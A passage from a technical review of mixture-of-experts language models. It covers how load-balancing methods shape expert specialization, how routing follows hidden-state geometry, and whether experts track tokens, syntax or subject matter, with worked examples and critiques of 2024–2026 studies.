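The same router can have a very different load-balancing loss depending on which tokens are included in the calculation. For example, a layer might have four experts, one each for code, law, medicine and fiction, and a router that always sends each text to the right one. In a batch that mixes the four subjects equally, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and the loss is 1, the value for even use. In a batch of only code, the code expert gets every token and the loss is 4. The router can reduce this loss only by sending some of the code to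 the other three experts.

This situation arises in ordinary training because engineers split the batch for each training step, which may contain a thousand sequences, among many processors. Each processor works on a micro-batch of a few sequences, often from a single subject. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that most open training software computes the loss separately for each micro-batch and then averages the results. With four micro-batches, each on a different subject, the average for the dedicated experts is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4, even though the experts are perfectly balanced over the whole batch.

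They solve this by first pooling the counts from all the processors. If the pooled shares are all ¼, every micro-batch has a loss of 4 × ¼ × (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄) = 1, however it distributes its own probabilities. The processors only need to exchange one count per expert. When there are too few processors to cover the whole batch at once, the counts can accumulate over several rounds.

Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes with both methods. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and GSM8k is a set of arithmetic word problems.

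| Total parameters | Sequences balanced together | MMLU | GSM8k | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 | 41.6 | 13.6 | 8.167 |
| 3.4 billion | 512 | 43.5 | 15.3 | 8.038 |
| 15 billion | 16 | 60.0 | 48.1 | 5.778 |
| 15 billion | 512 | 60.8 | 54.3 | 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 8 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 5.862 |
| 43 billion | 128 | 57.3 | 46.3 | 5.779 |

Perplexity improves by only 1% to 3%, but it does so at every model size and with little slowdown in training. On the 43-billion-parameter model, balancing over more sequences slowed training by 5.8%, mostly because some processors briefly had more work than others. Adding back a very weak micro-batch loss reduced the slowdown to 2.6%.

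A larger batch helps mainly because its tokens cover more varied subjects. Having more tokens also makes the estimate of how busy each expert is less noisy, but this has little effect. Qiu and colleagues separated the two effects by computing the load-balancing loss on random samples of tokens from the whole batch, each as small as a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the whole batch (8.038) and clearly better than with real micro-batches (8.167). Weakening the micro-batch loss did not produce the same improvement, since perplexity stayed above 8.15 even at an eighth of the usual strength.

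The balancing method also affected how much the experts specialized. With micro-batch balancing, the router used the experts about equally on every subject and chose none of them for more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. With balancing over the whole batch, many experts each received more than 20% of the tokens in mathematics. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly counted how often the router chose each expert. They did not remove experts to see which abilities got worse, so their results do not yet show what each expert does.

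The router's patterns of assigning tokens to experts form early in training. In a run of 100,000 steps, switching to whole-batch balancing after 10,000 steps gave only about half the improvement of using it from the start. Starting with whole-batch balancing and dropping it at the halfway point lost nearly all of the improvement.

Even whole-batch balancing restricts how experts can specialize. Suppose the training text is half code, a quarter law and a quarter medicine, and the layer has one expert for each subject and a fourth that is idle. The loss is 4 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/16) = 1.5. Splitting the code evenly between two experts lowers it to 1. Experts that specialize by subject therefore minimize the loss only if each subject's share of the experts matches its share of the training text.

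Small batches also affect what the experts have in common. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that if balancing spreads each subject over all the experts, every expert has to handle pieces of many unrelated subjects. What routers do in finished models is covered in "Whether routing follows tokens, syntax or subject matter".

### Balancing without a loss

Another disadvantage of a load-balancing loss is that it can push the model's weights in a different direction than the prediction task does (*Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, 2026). DeepSeek's models mostly avoid this by giving each expert an adjustable bias. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when it chooses the top k, but leaves it out of the weights that mix the outputs. After each training step, the bias goes down slightly for overloaded experts and up slightly for underused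 ones.

In the example with four experts, suppose expert 2 has been overloaded and has a bias of −0.1, while expert 4 has been underused and has a bias of +0.1. With the biases added, expert 2's selection score is 0.237 − 0.1 = 0.137 and expert 4's is 0.087 + 0.1 = 0.187, so the router selects expert 4 instead of expert 2. The mixing weights still come from the original probabilities, and are 0.88 for expert 1 and 0.12 for expert 4. DeepSeek-V4 changes the biases by 0.001 per step, so a bias of 0.1 takes at least 100 steps to build up.

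The batch still matters with this method, because the bias updates depend on which tokens are counted. When Qiu and colleagues updated the biases from counts over only 4 sequences, perplexity was 8.521, worse than with the ordinary loss. With 512 sequences, it was 8.080. DeepSeek-V4 also keeps a very weak balancing loss within each sequence to prevent extreme imbalance.

### Similar hidden states go to similar experts

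Load balancing controls how many tokens each expert gets, but not which ones. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that specialization comes from how the model arranges its hidden states, and that routing merely reflects this arrangement. The router only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so it can't give very different scores to nearly identical hidden states.

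Their first proposition makes this precise. Take two tokens with hidden states h and h′, and let d = h − h′ be the difference. Split d into a part along the r strongest directions in the hidden states, d_main, and whatever is left over, d_rest. Then

‖Wh − Wh′‖ ≤ s‖d_main‖ + ‖W d_rest‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers and s is the most that the router can stretch any difference along the main directions. If the hidden states vary mostly along those directions, the last term is small. Two tokens that are close along the main directions must then get similar scores.

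For the four experts in the example, s is about 2.04 if both directions count as main ones. Moving the hidden state from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1.1) shifts it by a distance of 0.14, so the scores can move by at most 0.29. They move by 0.15. The second- and third-highest scores are one point apart, so the token still goes to experts 1 and 2.

This is a fact about matrices, so it holds for an untrained router too. The only assumption is that the leftover part is small, which Wang and colleagues found to be true in DeepSeek V2 Lite when they kept 1,200 directions.

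The proposition isn't true in reverse, because very different hidden states can get the same scores. Kimi K3's router turns 7,168 numbers into 896 scores, so a hidden state can change in at least 6,272 independent directions without affecting any score. The mathematics therefore supports only the "sufficient" part of the claim in the paper's abstract that similar hidden states are "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar use of experts.

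Wang and colleagues tested the proposition on five trained models. They ran 16 passages of web text through each and compared every pair of tokens at the middle layer. Tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, and tokens with different hidden states sometimes did too. They then compared 100 whole passages of ordinary web text and 100 of mathematics. Passages with similar average hidden states tended to use similar experts, and passages from different collections had less similar hidden states than passages from the same one. This would explain why experts can appear to specialize by subject even though the router does not classify tokens by subject.

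Similar scores don't guarantee the same experts, however, because a tiny change can swap two experts that are nearly tied. In another test, Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions. The top expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. The directions that the proposition treats as leftovers therefore still determine many of the lower-ranked experts.

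The proposition also doesn't cover every MoE layer. In the first three MoE layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a fixed rule picks the experts from the token's identity alone, so the same token goes to the same experts in every context.

### Directions that all tokens share

The second proposition describes how load balancing affects the router. Suppose every token's hidden state consists of a part that all tokens share, μ, and a part of its own that averages to zero over the batch. The shared part adds the same amounts to every token's expert scores. If it adds 0.2 to expert 1, nothing to expert 2, −0.2 to expert 3 and 0.1 to expert 4, the router gives a token with only the shared part probabilities of about 29%, 24%, 20% and 27% for the four experts. The tokens' own parts roughly cancel out in the average, so the average probabilities over the batch are uneven in the same way.

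Load balancing removes this tilt. According to the proposition, a router that comes close to perfect balance must give every expert nearly the same score for the shared part. Adding the same amount, such as 0.2, to all four scores changes neither the probabilities nor the top k, so routing depends only on the differences between tokens.

The proof assumes a simplified balancing loss that uses only the average probabilities, a router trained only for balance, and scores close to zero. Real routers also have to help predict the next word, and their scores can be large. Wang and colleagues therefore expect training to weaken the shared directions but not remove them completely.

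Their evidence for this is suggestive. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer, hidden states become more alike in deeper layers, but the router's scores don't converge to the same degree. The router responds relatively weakly to the direction the hidden states share. DeepSeek V2 Lite, which was also trained with a balancing loss, shows a similar pattern. Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which were trained without one, don't show it.

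But those two models also used a different training algorithm, Muon. In Trinity Mini, the hidden states don't become more alike with depth, so the router has less to suppress. A fair test would train the same model twice, changing only the balancing method.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the second proposition may explain Qiu and colleagues' finding that small batches prevent experts from specializing by subject. If a batch contains only code, all its tokens share the feature of being code, so balancing pushes the router to ignore that feature. In a mixed batch, the feature distinguishes some tokens from others, so the router can use it. Wang and colleagues did not train any models to test this explanation.

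Their broader claim, that specialization is a property of the hidden states and not of the routing, is probably too strong. W determines which differences between hidden states affect routing. Shazeer and colleagues also note that training signals pass back through the router into the layers before it, so learning to route tokens well can change the hidden states. Training could therefore encourage a chosen division of labor by changing how tokens are assigned, for instance by reserving a pool of experts for each document, as "Training experts to divide the work by subject" describes.

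## Whether routing follows tokens, syntax or subject matter

A hidden state can carry information about the current token, its grammatical role and the subject of the text, and a router could respond to any of these. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe a debate between researchers who found experts for broad domains, such as biology or code, and researchers who found that routing mostly follows individual tokens or syntax. Both sides rely mainly on counts of which tokens go to which experts, and these counts are easy to misread.

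### Counting an expert's tokens

*OLMoE* (2024) is the report on a fully open MoE model with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. It defines an expert's specialization in a domain as

(tokens from the domain that go to the expert) / (all tokens from the domain).

In a model that picks eight of 64 experts for each token, a router that ignored its input and used all experts equally would send 12.5% of each domain's tokens to each expert. In Mixtral, which picks two of eight experts, the share would be 25%.

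One can also start from the expert and compare the domain's share of its tokens with the domain's share of the whole text. The two approaches give the same ratio, because

P(domain | expert) / P(domain) = P(expert | domain) / P(expert).

A ratio of 1 means the expert receives as many of the domain's tokens as expected from its overall workload, and a ratio of 2 means it receives twice as many.

Suppose a text collection is half code and half fiction, and each token is either a symbol (a bracket, an equals sign, a comma) or a word.

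| | Symbols | Words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Fiction | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a router sends every symbol to expert A and every word to other experts. Expert A receives 500 tokens, 80% of them from code, although code is 50% of the text. Code is therefore overrepresented by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, because it contains more symbols than the rest of the text. The router treats a comma in a novel exactly like a comma in a program, so this ratio doesn't show that A is a code expert.

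To test whether vocabulary alone explains an expert's preference for a domain, one can calculate the share of the domain's tokens the expert would receive if routing depended only on the token. This means multiplying each token type's share of the domain by the fraction of that type the router sends to the expert across all domains, then adding the results. In the code example, symbols make up 40% of tokens and expert A receives all of them but no other tokens, so the prediction is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 40%. This matches the share A actually receives, so vocabulary explains the whole preference. If A received symbols only when they came from code, it would get 80% of all symbols. The prediction would then be 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, and vocabulary alone would not explain the actual 40%.

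Passing this test doesn't prove that the router responds to subject matter. A period serves a different function in "3.14" than at the end of a sentence, and a router could route the two differently without any information about whether the text is mathematics.

### Experts for punctuation and word classes

Early studies mostly listed the tokens an expert received and looked for a pattern. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes experts that specialized in punctuation, numbers, proper names, verbs and colors. *ST-MoE* (2022) examined transformers with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. According to the review, specialization was clearer in the encoder.

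The ST-MoE researchers also trained a model on several languages and found that experts again specialized in things like numbers, proper names, and conjunctions and articles, across English, French, Japanese and Chinese, rather than in individual languages as they had expected. One expert for prepositions and conjunctions received both "for" and "pour". The researchers attributed the lack of language experts to load balancing within groups of two to four sequences, which contain at most a few languages. Small batches cause the same problem for subjects. Balancing over the whole batch usually made both the balance and the model worse, though Qiu and colleagues later got the opposite result.

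These lists show that some experts have readable patterns, but not how many do. *ST-MoE* also notes that models with fixed, random routing perform competitively. Readable routing patterns are therefore not necessarily what makes an MoE model work well.

A router might send "the", "of" and "and" to the same expert because they are common, not because of their grammar. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested this with common content words, such as "time" and "city". These should be routed like "the" and "of" if routing follows frequency, and like rare content words if it follows syntax. Syntax explained the grouping better in all eight layers, and its advantage tended to grow with depth. For example, one expert received the less common "both" and "each" along with the very common "were" and "are". The study used its own routing design, so other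 models may differ.

### No topic experts in Mixtral

Mistral's paper *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) looked for experts that specialized in subjects such as mathematics, biology and philosophy. It measured how often the router chose each expert, as either first or second choice, on different parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and reported results for the first, middle and last layers.

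Routing distributions were very similar for physics and mathematics papers written in LaTeX, abstracts of biomedical papers, and philosophy papers. Only DM Mathematics, a set of mathematics exercises, had a slightly different distribution. The researchers called the lack of patterns by topic surprising.

"Mixtral of Experts" also reports that consecutive tokens often went to the same expert. Neighboring tokens are usually different, so this suggests that Mixtral's router responds to something besides the current token, even if that isn't the topic.

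### Routing by token in OpenMoE

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, ran a more systematic search on a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 experts per MoE layer and two active experts per token. They compared routing across several kinds of category:

- Domains such as books, code and Wikipedia had nearly uniform routing. Expert 21 slightly preferred code, and expert 10 slightly preferred books.
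- Programming languages made little difference, even when the comparison included Assembly and BlitzMax as well as Java and Python.
- Human languages made a clear difference. Both forms of written Chinese preferred experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean preferred expert 14.
- Individual tokens made the most difference. The token "ed" appears at the end of many unrelated words, but the router nearly always sent it to the same few experts.

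Xue and colleagues concluded that context has little effect on where the router sends a token. Similar tokens often went to the same expert. For example, "can", "will" and "would" were among the tokens most often sent to expert 31, and "have", "has" and "had" were among those most often sent to expert 30.

In Expert 21, routing by vocabulary looked like routing by subject matter. The expert received much of the code and mathematics, but the tokens most often routed to it included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both. The differences between languages could have the same explanation, because words from different languages usually have different tokens in OpenMoE's vocabulary.

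Routing by token had a practical drawback because each expert could process only a limited number of tokens. If a conversation contained many line breaks, the expert that usually received them reached its limit, and the model skipped that expert for later tokens routed to it. Xue and colleagues think this is probably why the chat version's score fell from 4.69 on the first turn of a conversation to 3.26 on the second.

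### Domain preference in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3

The OLMoE researchers found much stronger domain preferences. In the first layer, one expert received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv, a collection of scientific papers, against the 12.5% expected by chance. Many other experts received far more or far fewer tokens from scientific papers or GitHub code than chance would predict. Routing on general web text was much more even, as expected for text that mixes many subjects. The same analysis of Mixtral gave nearly uniform routing everywhere.

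Some of this preference also comes from vocabulary. In a middle layer, tokens from code and scientific papers often went to the same experts. One of these experts received tokens such as "sq", "GHz" and "YR", and the researchers suggest that measurements are common in both. Other experts in that layer specialized in religious words, family members or place names.

But vocabulary probably can't explain the first-layer arXiv expert. Scientific papers are full of ordinary words like "the", and nearly all of these must have gone to that expert too. If it received a much smaller share of the tokens from other domains, the router was using context. The router can do this even in the first layer, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens before the router acts.

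*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares two models on three domains from the Pile. One used a loss that balances the experts within each sequence, and the other used adjustable biases that balance them over a batch. The experts in the second model specialized more by domain. Balancing over a batch seems to improve prediction only slightly. In smaller test models with about 1 billion parameters, the prediction loss was 2.258 with sequence balancing and 2.253 with batch balancing, whether the batch method used biases or an ordinary balancing loss.

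Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of the vocabulary explanation in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They studied six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. For each domain, they found the neurons inside the experts that contributed most to a layer's output, accounting for the router's weight on each expert. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. The gap largely remained when they included only token types that occur in all the domains. The result concerns neurons and not routing alone, but it is good evidence that MoE layers treat the same tokens differently in different domains.

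Zhou and colleagues then identified experts that contained unusually many of a domain's neurons and checked the routing on new text. In OLMoE, these experts' share of the router's choices was 13.5 percentage points higher on their own domain than on the others. The difference was 26 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and under 4 in the older Qwen1.5-MoE.

Some apparent domain effects may be effects of format. Zhou and colleagues found that the top neurons for multiple-choice questions and for open-ended text of the same kind overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with more than 60% within either format. A study that compares history exam questions with worked arithmetic solutions therefore changes both subject and format.

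### Experts for particular languages

*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) uses Wikipedia articles in languages with different scripts because these seem like the easiest domains for a router to separate. Many tokens still don't belong to any one language, because digits, punctuation and names appear in all of them. A classifier trained to identify the language from the token was right only 79% of the time. In this study, routing is therefore expected to specialize only for tokens typical of one language, and the rest can go to any expert.

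This helps reconcile the results on languages. An expert for numbers can serve every language, as in ST-MoE, while other experts mostly receive Chinese characters, as in OpenMoE. In their work on the geometry of routing, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite two 2026 studies that used routing patterns to find language-specific experts and improve performance in languages with little training data. If changing how a model uses these experts improves its performance in a language, the experts probably do more than receive that language's tokens.

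### Why the models differ

The contrast between Mixtral, OpenMoE and OLMoE could have several explanations, and the models differ in too many ways for us to tell which is right by comparing them. The table also includes two other models.

| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token | Copied from a dense model | Routing by token | Domain preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | Probably | Weak | Very weak |
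| OpenMoE-8B | 32 | 2 | No | Strong | Weak |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 64 | 6 | No | Strong | – |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | No | Strong for some experts | Strong for some domains |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4 | Yes | – | Weak |

**Copied experts.** Developers can save computation by "upcycling" a trained dense model, which means copying its feed-forward layers to initialize the experts. The experts then start out nearly identical, and training may not push them far apart. Both *OLMoE* and Xue and colleagues suggest this as the reason for Mixtral's weak specialization, assuming that Mixtral was upcycled from the dense model Mistral 7B. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen1.5-MoE also began as a dense model and had the smallest difference between domains of the six models that Zhou and colleagues tested. But copying can't explain why OpenMoE, whose experts did not start as copies, has hardly any domain preference.

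**Number of experts.** Each of Mixtral's experts handles about a quarter of all tokens, so none can be very narrow. Even an expert that received every token from a domain would get only four times its average share. In OLMoE, the maximum is eight times. The number of experts can't fully explain domain preferences, though, since OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE have almost the same number and very different preferences.

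Balancing is the explanation with the best support, because researchers have trained otherwise similar models with different balancing methods. Qiu et al. and the DeepSeek team both found that balancing over more varied text strengthens domain preferences.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that OpenMoE's router ignored context because the model had not trained long enough. OpenMoE trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, compared with roughly 5 trillion for OLMoE, and scored 26.2% on the four-choice MMLU test, where guessing gives 25%. However, Xue and colleagues compared checkpoints taken every 200 billion tokens and found that the preferred experts for "ed" and "an" barely changed. These experts stayed the same even after the team cut the share of code in the training data from 52% to 15% and changed the training objective.

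OLMoE's routing also settled early. About 1% of the way through training, the router chose up to 60% of the experts it would choose for the same token at the end, compared with 12.5% by chance. By 40% of the way through, the overlap was up to 80%. More training of the same kind would therefore probably not have changed OpenMoE's routing much.

OLMoE's experts had stronger vocabulary preferences in later layers, even though hidden states mostly reflect the token itself in early layers and gain more information from the context in later ones. These later preferences had more to do with the token the model was about to predict than with the one it had just read. For example, the token after "apple" might be "pie" in a recipe and "Inc" in a financial report, so a late router could send the two uses of "apple" to different experts and still be following vocabulary. Comparing how the same input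 token is routed in two domains would not reveal this, because domains also differ in which tokens are likely to come next.

Layer depth doesn't explain the disagreement between studies either. Mixtral's routing showed no clear topic pattern in its first, middle or last layer, and Xue and colleagues found no significant differences between OpenMoE's layers.

The disagreement persists in newer models. Lasy and colleagues repeated the Pile test on a more recent model and found that the mix of sources among each expert's tokens roughly matched the mix in the whole text. Broad domains may be the wrong categories. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that the experts in one model specialize in much finer features (see "What a single expert does").

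### A core of experts for every subject

A model could have some experts for particular domains and others that it uses in every domain. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for the second kind with a method they call CommitteeAudit. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, such as mathematics, the humanities, and law and business. In each layer of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, they ranked the experts by the average weight the router gave them in each domain.

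An expert was a candidate if it ranked among the top k in at least eight of the nine domains, where k is the number of experts the model uses per token. The researchers kept the candidates that no other candidate beat on both average rank and consistency of rank, and they call this group the "standing committee".

Different domains had very similar top experts. In OLMoE, two domains typically shared seven or eight of their top eight experts. Each layer had a core of one to five experts, which could receive a large part of the routing weight. In one late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the weight. This model also has two shared experts, but some of its routed experts still became generalists.

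These figures can't describe all the text the models process. If a model used its experts equally, four of 64 would have about 6% of the weight. *OLMoE* reports fairly even use of experts on general web text, yet Wang, Xu and colleagues found three experts with 44% of the weight in the OLMoE model's last layer. Their measurements must come from tokens that are unusual in some way.

The likely reason is that, by default, they recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same cue, such as "Answer:". If these did, the router would choose similar experts at that token for law and chemistry, even if it had routed the rest of the two questions very differently.

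A second test used web text in ten languages, sorted into four groups. It also found small cores, which received between 12% and 66% of the routing weight, so a fixed ending is probably not the whole explanation. But in the 14 layers for which the paper reports both tests, only eight of the 28 experts in the web-text cores were also in the exam core for the same layer. Chance would produce about one match. So a few experts seem to be useful for very different kinds of text, but most members of the "standing" committee change with the data.

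Which experts belong to the core also depends on how many are active. When the researchers reduced the number of active experts in OLMoE from eight to six, only 39% of the core experts remained in the core. With four active experts, 17% did.

The core experts matter for the model's answers. Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked DeepSeek-V2-Lite from using its core experts in one layer at a time, and the table shows the results on MMLU.

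| Core removed from | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Layer 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| Layer 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| Layer 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

In layer 10, the core was a single expert. Losing knowledge would normally reduce a model to guessing, which is right 25% of the time. This model did far worse than that even on the questions it answered, so the removal may have mainly disrupted how it produces an answer in the required form. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare these results with those from removing other experts that the model uses equally often.

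They also found that question words such as "which" and "what" and common words such as "the" and "in" went to the same core experts in several domains, whereas chemical symbols and financial terms were spread over many experts. This fits the earlier findings on syntax. Text on every subject uses question words, articles and prepositions, so experts that handle them will look general-purpose in any comparison of domains.

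### Domain experts and driver experts

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, tried to separate three roles that experts play in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE. A general expert has no strong preference between domains. A domain expert is one that the router chooses often and with high confidence in a particular domain. A driver expert has a routing score that strongly affects the model's output, which they tested by changing the score slightly and measuring how much the predictions changed. An expert can be both a domain expert and a driver.

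The three domains were MMLU exam questions, arithmetic word problems, and dialogue from a television show, for which the task was to name the speaker's emotion. General experts were the most common type in all three. Domain experts tended to receive content words, such as "treaty" and "hypertension" in MMLU, while driver experts received words such as "how", "because" and "therefore".

When Hu and colleagues increased the scores of Mixtral's domain experts, its accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 80.1% to 82.1%. Reducing those scores instead lowered accuracy to 78.1%, and reducing the scores of driver experts lowered it to 75.2%. A small number of experts that the router often chooses can therefore have a disproportionate effect on accuracy.

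However, in each of the three models, Hu and colleagues report the same arithmetic accuracy whether they increase the weights of domain experts or driver experts, which looks like a copying error. They also call Mixtral the most specialized of the three, contrary to the other studies. They base this on experts with low scores, although by their own definition a high score indicates specialization. They don't report the effect of changing the weights of general experts by the same amount.

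### One word in two contexts

If routing depended only on the token, a word would always go to the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this in gpt-oss-20b by putting the word "apple" in an everyday passage and in a passage about programming. In the first layer, the router sent the word to mostly the same experts both times, but in later layers the experts were increasingly different. The result was similar for a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts.

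This contradicts OpenMoE's result as a general rule, at least for later layers. But it involves only a couple of examples and doesn't show which aspect of the context matters. The router could be responding to the subject matter, the sense of the word or the likely next token.

### Two solutions to one problem

People who talk about a "mathematics expert" might expect two solutions to the same problem to use similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took 30 problems from a mathematics competition and solutions from 60 reasoning models, each of which attempted every problem four times. They ran the solutions through three MoE models and found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing choices in each solution. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either.

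The overlap was about 60% both when two different models solved the same problem and when one model solved two different problems. It was considerably higher when the same model attempted the same problem twice. This pattern held in every layer of all three MoE models.

An overlap of 60% is not low in absolute terms, since two equally large sets would have three quarters of their experts in common. Surprisingly, changing the author affects routing about as much as changing the problem. Reasoning models phrase and check their work in their own ways, so a router that responds to words and style would behave this way.

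Every solution in the experiment was about mathematics, so the result isn't evidence against domain preference. The same researchers found that mathematical passages and ordinary web text tend to use different experts. Domain preferences can be real across large collections of text and still reveal little about how a model handles a particular problem.

### From the prompt to the answer

Most routing studies run a model on existing text, often short exam questions. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick checked whether routing on the prompt predicts routing while the model writes its answer. They gave Ling-mini, an MoE chat model, pairs of related requests. One pair asked for explanations of different concepts in the same style, another asked about one concept in plain and in mathematical language, and a third asked for solutions to competition problems in different languages.

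The router used nearly the same experts for both prompts in every pair. Once the model began to answer, some pairs stayed similar and others quickly diverged, and the routing on the prompts did not predict which.

In gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost the same experts in the later layers, but their routing diverged as the model worked on its answer to the question. To test whether the unused experts mattered, the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing the ones the model had used most on one handwritten paragraph. This raised the loss by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but by much more when the text also included answers.

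They suspect this happens because gpt-oss-20b starts all its answers in much the same way. If the last layers are already preparing that opening, they will have similar hidden states for very different prompts, and the router will choose similar experts. ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't use this reasoning format, showed no comparable effect, and removing the chat formatting from gpt-oss-20b's prompts weakened the effect in that model.

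Such an effect would be strongest at the last token of an exam question, so some of the "standing committee" may be experts that help a model begin its answer. Deleting experts because a model hardly used them on a set of prompts could remove some that it needs a few sentences later.

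## What a single expert does

Routing counts show which tokens reach an expert, but not what the expert does with them. Three studies of this question from 2026 reached different conclusions. In April, Herbst and colleagues concluded that most experts perform a small task that a person can name, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a markup language for scientific papers. In October, Lasy and colleagues concluded that a typical expert handles a collection of unrelated things. In November, Zhou and colleagues traced each domain to neurons in many experts.

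### Superposition in toy experts

In theory, experts should be easier to understand than the layers of a dense model. If the router sends two features to different experts, the features don't share neurons, so they can't interfere with each other as they do in superposition.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea with toy networks that compress 100 numbers, each representing a feature, and then reconstruct them. The dense network had 20 numbers to store the features in. The MoE networks also had 20 numbers, divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts, and a router chose which experts to run.

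The score was the number of features a network represented per stored number, so anything above 1 means superposition. The dense network scored highest, and the score fell as the number of experts grew. For an MoE network, the formula is

features per stored number = (p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ + …)/(km),

where F is roughly the number of features an expert represents, m is how many numbers it can store, k is how many experts run at once, and p is how much the network uses the expert.

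Part of the fall may come from the formula. Chaudhari and colleagues describe p both as the probability that the network uses an expert and as the expert's average weight in the output. The probabilities add up to k, but the weights add up to 1. The networks with 4, 10 and 20 experts ran 1, 2 and 5 at once, so if they used the weights, dividing by k lowered the scores of the two larger networks. This doesn't affect the comparison between the dense network and the four-expert network, because k is 1 in both.

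Although the MoE networks had less superposition, they all reconstructed the features less accurately than the dense network. Adding experts narrowed the gap. In a different experiment, where all features were equally important, the experts put every feature in superposition. In theory, an MoE network could avoid superposition by having a separate expert for every combination of features. With 20 features, of which at most five are present at once, this would take 15,504 experts.

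The paper uses "monosemantic" to mean free of superposition. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as in the earlier weather network, so these toy results don't show that a neuron inside an expert has a single meaning.

### Simple concepts in single neurons

Herbst and colleagues tested neurons in six MoE models and six dense ones. They chose 58 concepts that are easy to label automatically, such as "noun", "numerator of a fraction" and "function call". For each concept, they picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If a classifier works well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the concept.

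They scored the classifiers with a measure called F1,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P, the precision, is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and R, the recall, is the share of true cases the classifier finds.

In MoE models, one neuron was often nearly as good as 64, while the dense models usually needed more. OLMoE did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. The advantage grew as routing became sparser. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth of its experts for each token, scored higher than Mixtral, which uses a quarter.

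However, the method favors MoE models, because for each concept the researchers reported only the best layer and, in MoE models, the best expert in that layer. They therefore picked the best of 32 classifiers for OLMo-7B, 256 for Mixtral, 1,024 for OLMoE and 6,144 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The best classifier will look better when there are more to choose from, so this selection could explain some of the trend with sparser routing.

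The other problem is that the router has already partly sorted the tokens. The researchers started with samples in which half the tokens had the concept, but tested each expert only on the tokens it received. If 90% of those tokens are nouns, a classifier that calls every token a noun has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.95, even if none of the expert's neurons responds to nouns in particular. The paper describes no rebalancing after routing.

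These results are good evidence that routers and experts together separate simple concepts well, but weaker evidence that the neurons themselves are less polysemantic. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in dense models already have one main function, there may be little difference to find.

### One label per expert

An expert as a whole might not have a single meaning even if each of its neurons did. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons in each layer, and each neuron could detect something different. Herbst and colleagues argue that the router makes the expert coherent by sending it only related tokens.

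To test this, they labeled more than 1,000 experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B automatically. They ran each model on about 2 million tokens of text, cut into snippets of 32 tokens. For each expert, they found the 40 snippets where it had the strongest effect on the residual stream at some token, measured as

router's weight on the expert × length of the expert's output.

A language model received 20 of these snippets, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words for the expert. The same model then received only the label and 20 new snippets, ten from the rest of the expert's top 40 and ten from other experts in the same layer. It identified the snippets that it judged to fit the label. Most experts had an F1 above 0.8, and Qwen3's experts often exceeded 0.9.

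Some of the labels are very specific. One expert in the second layer of OLMoE completes chemical and biological terms such as "glutamine". An expert in ERNIE-4.5 continues phrases after words like "and" and "or", and one in Qwen3 handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

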